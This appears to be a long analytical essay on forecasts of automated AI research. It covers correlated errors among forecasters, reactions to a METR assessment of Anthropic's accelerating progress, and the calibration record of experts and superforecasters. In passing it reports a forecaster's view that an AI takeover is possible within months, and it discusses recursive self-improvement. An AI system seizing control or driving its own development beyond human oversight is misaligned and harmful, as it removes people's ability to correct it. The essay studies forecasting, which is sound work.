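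Forecasters who share data can still reach different conclusions. Kokotajlo preferred to assume that each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. When he assumed a constant doubling time instead, his model's date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he kept the doubling time constant but used the faster pace of recent models, about four months, he got 2030. Neither change used new measurements. If several people use METR's data and all get dates around 2030, they probably also share an assumption about how the trend continues, which has much less evidence behind it than the data.

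The project has since come to rely less on time horizons. By mid-2026 it was combining three methods, based on time horizons, the speed-up AI gives programmers, and the growth of AI companies' revenue. This should help if the three have different weaknesses. But estimates of the speed-up rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, which many other forecasters also use.

Models spread between forecasters as well. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa reduced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. His version works like this:

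- AI can do a fraction *f* of research tasks, and people do the rest. AI finishes its tasks so fast that only the human tasks take time, so the effective amount of labour is the human workforce divided by 1 − *f*. At *f* = 50% it doubles, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold.
- Labour and computing power together improve AI software, with diminishing returns.
- Better software and more computing power raise *f* along an S-shaped curve. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes an improvement of somewhere between 4.5-fold and 67-fold, depending on the setting.

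In the median simulation, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

This forecast isn't independent of the first, because Kwa began with the other model and took his settings from "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". In one important change, he left out time horizons, which he thought were too poorly defined to support precise forecasts, and entered the speed of software progress directly. His model therefore shows that the early dates don't depend on extrapolating time horizons or on most of the original's complications, but it doesn't test the assumptions both models share, such as the idea that automation will continue along a smooth curve.

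Kwa also writes that, after trying variations of the AI Futures Model, he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. His experiments are relevant to that claim, but variations on one model can cover only a small part of what a reasonable person might assume.

In an online discussion of the model, Kwa argued against very late dates using the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI in early 2026 was as useful as having 1.6 times as many software engineers. A member of the project replied that the figure on its website was out of date and should have been 1.8. The correction was minor, but the exchange shows how one group's guess can become part of another group's argument. A reader who compared only the two groups' final dates would not notice this.

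### The missing measurement

All this evidence concerns what people believe and where they got those beliefs. No published study appears to have estimated how strongly forecasting errors correlate within any of these circles.

In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that, on average, 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. If forecasters have a typical error of *s* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the expected variance among their forecasts is *s*²(1 − *r*), as before.

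If the experts judge their own uncertainty correctly, *s*² is 49 in these units. Disagreement of 51 then implies that *r* is about zero, so the 339 experts count as 339 independent forecasters. But if their typical errors are about 40% larger than they think, *s*² is about 98, *r* is about 0.48, and the panel counts as about two independent forecasters.

The same answers fit both cases, and moderate overconfidence is enough to account for the difference between them. As more of LEAP's questions resolve, researchers will be able to estimate how the panellists' errors correlate. To find out whether these errors are more alike within a circle than between circles, they would also need to know who works with, reads and advises whom.

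## Did forecasters copy one another or read the same evidence in November 2026?

In November 2026, many people who forecast automated AI research shortened their timelines within days of one another. They included Kokotajlo and Christiano, whom forum users had named in 2022 when asked whose judgement they relied on. This pattern could have resulted from copying, but these forecasters had also just read METR's new assessment of Anthropic. Their posts are dated and explain what changed their minds, so outsiders have an unusually good chance of telling whether they copied one another or responded to the same evidence.

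### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

The public case for this rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score so that people can compare models from different years. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 with other developers' models. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks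 less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but did not apply that guess to late 2025, when the acceleration began, because other factors had probably contributed then.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

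In August, Anthropic had publicly reported a significant speed-up that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and a statement that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and now thinks that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who took the August wording to mean "well below 2" would all have made the same mistake, even without talking to each other.

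### Who moved, and when

On 6 November Cotra, who had seen only the public version of METR's report, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years and wrote that a naive extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland had already given her comments or help, so the four were discussing the subject within a day of METR's publication, and perhaps earlier.

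On 9 November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had made only minor updates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the companies had been reporting this acceleration for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and it had given a figure of about 1.7 in its documentation for a Haiku model. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR's own team, were surprised. Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

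The AI Futures Project followed on 10 November, when all six of its authors forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress much. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The six also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Lifland and colleagues wrote that METR's report was the biggest of many influences on them.

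Others changed their forecasts over the next week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported on 18 November that Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He thought the changes were in the right direction but worried that some people were going "too far too fast".

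### The AI Futures Project had changed its mind before

The project had previously moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation about three years later than the previous model had, mostly because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point. Greenblatt also lowered his odds of early automation that year, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, because he had not seen the unusually fast progress that he had considered quite plausible.

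In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario against events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. By July the figure was nearer 75%.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, after METR published a new version of its time horizons and recent models continued its fast trend. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

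In August, Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines slightly again and said that better methods and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Three months later, a result occurred that had less than a 4% chance under their most aggressive forecast.

Forecasters who only repeated one another would be unlikely to make these revisions. Each time, the authors named the data or the change in the model that had led them to revise their forecasts, and they published the model's settings. But in April, as in November, much of the new data came from METR.

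### Why the model gave less than 4%

The result was at least a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall AI progress due to AI by November 2026. The project inferred 1.7 from METR's figures, and a simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

Kokotajlo's August numbers were well below this. They implied that by November coding would be about 2.5 times as fast as without AI. Even if AI sped up all other research work equally, which is a generous assumption, software would improve about 1.6 times as fast in Cotra's simple model, where software progress rises with the square root of labour. Since computing power would still grow at its old rate, overall progress would be only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. An overall speed-up of 1.7 would take four to six times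 as much labour, and more once the easy ideas had run out.

The AI Futures Model is more complicated than this calculation, and its authors reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. But the calculation suggests that deference accounts for little of the miss, though it did make Kokotajlo's forecast worse if METR is right. He had lengthened his doubling time from 3.6 months to 5 partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. With 3.6 months, coding would have been about 2.8 times as fast by November, and overall progress would still have been only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

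His starting point mattered more. He had estimated the current speed-up of coding at 2, but by November Anthropic's staff reported about 12 for their work. These are different quantities, and staff may exaggerate, but Cotra's estimate was close to theirs. Greenblatt, METR's team and the AI Futures Project all seem to have expected too little. They had exchanged views for years, and none of them had the internal data that METR later saw. Either fact could explain why they erred in the same direction.

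### Six routes to nearly the same year

The project's authors did not simply adopt METR's conclusion. They ran several separate calculations, which mostly gave dates in 2027:

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace, which METR had just estimated |
| Extend the growth in staff's reported speed-up | Mid-2028 | Self-reports by Anthropic's staff |
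| Extend the share of research work that AI does | Late 2027 | Anthropic's chart of its own automation |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 | The index and, for the December date, staff self-reports |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | An assumption that better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
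| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The 1.7 derived from METR's report |

Almost all the new data in this table comes from inside one company. If Anthropic's staff overrate AI's help, the mid-2028 and December 2027 dates are both too early. If METR's estimate of the pace is too high, it distorts the results of both the straight-line method and the filtered model. Those two also share a structure, because the straight-line method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the full model was used to judge which settings were plausible for it.

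The filtered model needs particular care because it keeps only the simulated futures in which AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the authors had considered very unlikely in August. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast date became later. A true speed-up below 1.7, which METR's wide range allows, would probably make it later still.

The same caution applies to agreement between groups. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's automation figures and found that AI could plausibly be close to doing all the research by the end of 2027. He remarked that this lined up with other methods. It matches the project's "late 2027", but both estimates extend the same figures, so they should be expected to agree.

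### Did Anthropic just catch up?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's progress accelerated but disputes the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes begun in 2024, pointed out that the pace of progress on the capability index had already suddenly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. That acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not accelerate in this way until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled too.

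Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asked why people shouldn't conclude that Anthropic had simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

Some of the other evidence fits. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found acceleration in three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. It warned that progress on other kinds of task might not have sped up as much. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined is also roughly what one might expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. METR itself thought other factors had helped start the acceleration.

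METR's published answer is that AI explains most of why progress is still fast, whatever started it. That could be right, but the supporting evidence is redacted, so a reader who finds nostalgebraist's account more natural can't learn what changed METR's mind or whether it would change theirs.

The two accounts predict different futures. A new training method should raise the pace once and then leave it steady, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should keep raising it. But a steady pace would not necessarily support long timelines, because the project's straight-line method assumes no further acceleration and still reaches a SAR in 2027. Nostalgebraist's argument is stronger against the claim that an explosive feedback loop has begun than against the early dates, unless the gains from reinforcement learning are about to run out.

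Another LessWrong user, dprkay, redrew METR's graph in several ways. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the data fit quite well if one assumes a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. dprkay guessed that the pace was about double by November but had been closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. Other possible explanations included noise and hiring, which two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report had mentioned. Anthropic redacted the explanation that one of the eleven favoured, revealing only that it was a "non-AI factor".

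### What arrived later in November

More evidence soon followed, some of it from outside Anthropic. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that the public models' research abilities were improving rapidly. Outsiders can test these models themselves, so this evidence depends less on trust, although it came from the same organisation.

OpenAI then published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. On 24 November METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Reinforcement learning can't have directly caused the faster fall, because it comes after pretraining.

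In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation. gw wrote that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied that backlog of research and then used computing power that it previously couldn't use well, the loss would fall quickly without much help from AI. gw did not claim to know that this had happened, but thought METR should have included it as the baseline explanation. This seems fair, since a backlog can be cleared only once, and the recent trend would be a poor guide to 2027 if it came from clearing one.

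On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan stressed that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, and also mentioned an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, Seth Lifland (2026), not to be confused with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, compared this with 179.4 for the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. A commenter calculated that the new score was on trend. The score is therefore evidence that the fast pace had continued, but one score on the existing trend can't show whether the pace is still rising.

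### Which explanation fits better?

If forecasters had mainly copied one another, we would expect people who read the same posts to end up near the same date, regardless of what they had believed before or how they interpreted METR's evidence. If they had responded to shared evidence, those who had expected the least acceleration should have changed their forecasts the most, while those who had already expected it should have kept theirs roughly the same.

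Mowshowitz is the best test of whether forecasters copied one another. He read Cotra, quoted her at length and discussed the AI Futures Project's new forecast in detail, yet he barely changed his own forecast and stayed below even odds for 2027. He said he had already made his large updates. The AI Futures Project, whose model had put the result in its extreme tail, changed its forecast a lot. Nostalgebraist read the same public data and disputed the cause. The forecasters behaved much more like people reacting to a document than like a group repeating its leader.

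The timing also fits, since METR's report came first and the project's calculations use numbers from it. But publication dates can't show who persuaded whom, because forecasters exchange drafts. Cotra's post and the project's post both argue that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling each researcher's output, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had commented on Cotra's post before it appeared. They may have worked this out separately or learned it from one another. The point is sound either way, but a reader who counts it as two independent discoveries may overestimate the support for it.

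Deference within the AI Futures Project is harder to rule out. Its methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and its authors had disagreed in August, yet all six settled on 2027. Their headline forecasts are all-things-considered, so each may give some weight to the other five forecasters' views. The independent impressions they had before discussing the report would show how much of the agreement came from METR's evidence and how much from deference to colleagues.

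Mowshowitz's complaint gives another reason to doubt that the evidence alone moved people. Anthropic had already published estimates of 1.5 and 1.7, which had not persuaded many forecasters, but METR's estimate of 1.9 persuaded many. Readers had reason to trust METR more, since it had taken no payment from Anthropic and had seen internal data. METR also judged that AI was the main cause. Still, a forecaster who ignored Anthropic's figures and accepted a slightly higher one from METR was responding partly to METR's reputation.

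Outsiders had no other basis for the 80% figure. If AI caused only 40% of the acceleration, and overall progress was 1.9 times the old pace, then AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.36 instead of 1.7. The lower factor is close to what Kokotajlo's August numbers imply in the rough calculation above. So most of the August forecast's apparent failure, and much of the case that a feedback loop is already running, depend on a guess whose grounds Anthropic redacted.

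Forecasters disagreed about what follows from the 80%, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic could independently assess the figure itself, so on this point relying on shared evidence is the same as deferring. If METR guessed wrong, everyone who used the figure is wrong in the same direction, even those who read no one else's forecast. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let some people outside this circle see whether the hidden evidence supports the number.

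## Have forecasters of AI progress been overconfident, and in which direction?

Nobody can score a forecast of automated AI research until the milestone arrives. But many forecasts about benchmarks, company revenue and other signs of AI progress have resolved since 2022, so we can check how far off different groups were and whether they expected too much or too little.

### Experts and superforecasters

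In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved. On four of these, AI did much better than most participants expected. The table gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the results AI later reached.

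| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these percentages are the chances forecasters gave AI of doing at least this well, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many questions, since half the results should beat their median forecast. The experts' forecasts were therefore too low, but by less than 24.6% might suggest.

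If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' a chance of 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The four misses may therefore be little more evidence of error than a single miss would be.

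The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had seen similar errors in forecasting contests between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and that the superforecasters were furthest off. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, AI researchers had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

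Superforecasters look much better when the questions aren't about AI. Over all 38 resolved XPT questions, they and the experts were almost equally accurate. In climate technology, for example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. So the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly.

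Individually, the members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

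Other reviews also found that the direction of the error depends on the question. One, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures based on research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their predictions "just right" overall.

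### Recent forecasts, and a mistake that many people made

In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best AI model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That result is imprecise because, as a reader pointed out, the model solved 5 of 15 problems, so one more or one fewer would have changed its score by almost 7 points. Forecasts also varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

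LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizons became outdated nearly as quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person about 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3.1 hours.

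The experts' forecast implied that time horizons would double about every seven months. That was roughly the average pace from 2019 to 2025, but recent models had been improving faster, and Kokotajlo was by then assuming a doubling every four months.

In January, Cotra forecast that by December AI would complete tasks that take people 24 hours about half the time. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she went no higher than 24 because she couldn't tell whether the faster recent pace would last. In February, METR estimated that AI had already reached 12 hours, so even the old pace would lead to about 32 by December. In March, Cotra guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours, which requires a doubling about every three months.

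Cotra's correction could prove too large. METR's 95% confidence interval for the February estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its tests included only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. But the model had solved 14 of those at least once, and she also cited much longer projects, such as writing a web browser, that AI agents had completed fairly well.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that he too underestimated progress. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the newer, faster one. In August 2025, as a LEAP panellist, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also assumed that equal gains in percentage points were equally hard, but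 going from 10% to 20% may be no harder than going from 2% to 4%.

These forecasters could all have made this error without copying anyone. Averaging an old trend with a new one is sensible when the new one might be noise, and many careful people would do it.

Todd's scoring covers 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. By his own count, three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his ranges, and the other two were much too low. The comparison is useful but informal, since he chose the questions and graded himself. Some of his figures are also open to dispute. He says AI had reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, but the Forecasting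 Research Institute gives 33%, perhaps because they counted different sets of problems.

### Too low, or too sure?

Forecasts that are usually too low are biased, but not necessarily overconfident. Suppose Tess and Hugo each forecast many benchmark scores, giving ranges that they expect to contain the result 80% of the time. Both make random errors of typically 10 points. To allow for errors of that size, an 80% range should extend about 13 points either side of the forecast. Tess's ranges are that wide, but her forecasts are on average 10 points too low. Hugo's forecasts are right on average, but his ranges extend only 8.5 points either side.

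| | Result within the range | Result above the range | Result below the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess (biased) | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| Hugo (ranges too narrow) | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Tess and Hugo miss about equally often, so counting their misses wouldn't show that her forecasts are too low and his ranges are too narrow. Tess should raise her forecasts by 10 points and keep her ranges the same width, while Hugo only needs to widen his ranges by half. If he raised his forecasts by 10 points because people often say that forecasters underestimate AI, he would become as biased as Tess, in the other direction.

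Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lets readers look for both problems in a fairly close-knit group. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mainly recruited through its newsletter and X posts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety. Cotra took part and came third.

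| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
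| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the seven questions, the ranges contained the result 77% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. The forecasters don't seem to have been badly overconfident, although only about a third of those who answered each question gave a usable range. The revenue result looks more like Tess's problem, since the typical forecast was little more than half the true figure. But seven results are too few to judge calibration, however many people took part, because dozens of people missing the same revenue figure counts as only one surprise.

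The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and others afterwards. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3 scored 24%, already above the earlier group's median for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, that group's median turned out about 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high.

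Forecasts of automated AI research give more reason to suspect that forecasters' ranges are too narrow. In August 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's extended to 2070. Kokotajlo had made his forecast slightly more confident because methods based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. He described the three methods as agreeing "independently", but he had guessed the settings for all of them himself. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they might subconsciously have chosen settings that confirmed their existing views. If so, the methods shared an error that comparing them couldn't reveal. Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised the whole team.

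### When close-knit groups expected too much

Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, as the *AI 2027* team had. In the scenario, AI's score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the best real score was 74.5%. Some survey respondents had argued that companies were training their models hard for this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once a benchmark is partly solved. These were good arguments, and Epoch AI was puzzled that scores hadn't risen further. If such arguments were circulating among people who read the same blogs, they could have led many of them to make the same mistake.

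Both groups also expected the public to worry more about AI than it did. Lifland and colleagues call this the scenario's biggest predictive error, though they suspect they chose a poor measure of public concern. People who discuss a subject every day may well overestimate how much others think about it, and their friends are unlikely to correct them.

The scenario's most relevant error was its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 in the scenario. The actual speed-up was well below this when the team checked in February and again in August. The AI Futures Project explains that METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, had not yet come out when the team wrote the scenario. It later estimated that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had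 previously believed it was in early 2025. The team had therefore overestimated the current speed-up by most of a year's progress, which made its forecast too fast even if it was right about the rate of change.

Then in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's figures that the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. So within a few months, their forecasts of the speed-up had been too fast and then too slow. Some of this reversal is probably measurement error, since nobody can reliably measure the speed-up.

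*AI 2027* also described faster progress than its writers' median forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose a year close to the most likely one for AI to take over all human work. The median can be several years later than that if the probability peaks in 2027 and then declines slowly over decades. Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time the scenario came out. The team's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, but Lifland's median was 2030 because he added time for mistakes the model might contain. He later thought that 2030 looked closer to the truth. A reader who mistook the scenario for the group's median would have judged the group too harshly when progress fell behind it.

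Company leaders have made some of the clearest overestimates. They predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, agents would join the workforce and AI would be smarter than any human. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all of these predictions as missed. However, the site is anonymous and picks the loudest predictions, which are probably the most likely to fail. Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting* describes a more formal prediction that can soon be checked. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

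### Did close ties cause the errors?

Most groups underestimated progress on benchmarks, including superforecasters, economists and members of the public, most of whom don't work in AI safety or at AI companies. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those seven in September 2026. Copying within one small social circle can't explain why so many people outside it also underestimated progress.

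If anything, the close-knit group was more accurate about benchmarks. FrontierMath is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest respondents gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of that year. Todd's 32%, for a date a year later, was higher than most LEAP forecasts, although the panellists had seen several more months of progress.

People who always expect fast progress will look good whenever progress is fast, so their accuracy isn't strong evidence of better judgement. Epoch AI compared respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group predicted the benchmarks slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and people's views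 on long-term risks. Accuracy about next year's scores is therefore weak evidence of whose date for automated AI research to believe.

A circle of forecasters can also make errors of its own on top of an error that everyone shares. Suppose that forecasters in general give dates that are two years too late because they trust old trends, and that one circle's favourite model moves its members' dates a year earlier. Their dates will be only one year too late and look better than everyone else's, even though the model has added an error of its own. If the old trend becomes a good guide again, the same model will make their dates a year too early.

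### Are benchmarks a fair test?

It may be easier for AI to beat a benchmark than to automate research. Companies train their models to do well on prominent benchmarks, and benchmarks need tasks that are easy to score. METR designed RE-Bench to track the automation of AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on systems with millions of lines of code. So two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI research will be automated. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who disagree about how informative benchmarks are about progress towards human-level AI.

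Revenue partly answers this objection, because customers pay for AI that is useful to them, not for high scores. Forecasters underestimated revenue too. Todd reports that superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even in *AI 2027*, the leading company earns only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. The AI Digest respondents started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have given them only $19.2 billion for 2025, against the actual $30.4 billion. However, companies can earn more by selling the same abilities to more people, so revenue may rise much faster than AI's usefulness in research.

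AI's results in mathematics are harder to dismiss. Nobody knew the answers to these problems, so solving them was real research, and Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. But mathematicians and computers can check a proof once they have it, while an AI researcher often has to decide which experiment deserves weeks of scarce computing power and may never learn whether another would have been better. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence that AI can make that kind of judgement.

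Some forecasts of little change have also been right, such as the prediction by Todd and most others that AI would not have had large effects on economic output or employment by now. Past misses therefore give forecasters good reason to raise their next benchmark forecasts, but much less reason to bring their dates for automated AI research forward in proportion, because the record of forecasts about research speed-up is short, disputed and contains errors in both directions.

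## Does discussion help, and what does the Delphi method change?

On Estimize, the average forecast improved when users couldn't see one another's numbers. But people who never exchange views can't correct one another's mistakes. For example, one forecaster may know that a benchmark is flawed, while another may know how earlier predictions about automation turned out. Researchers have tested several ways of letting people share what they know, and the results at first seem contradictory.

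### When people see one another's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for accurate answers but not for agreeing.

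When students saw other people's answers, their own converged, but the group's error hardly changed. The truth also tended to be nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it, which made the range less useful to anyone consulting the group. Yet the students grew more confident than when they couldn't see others' answers.

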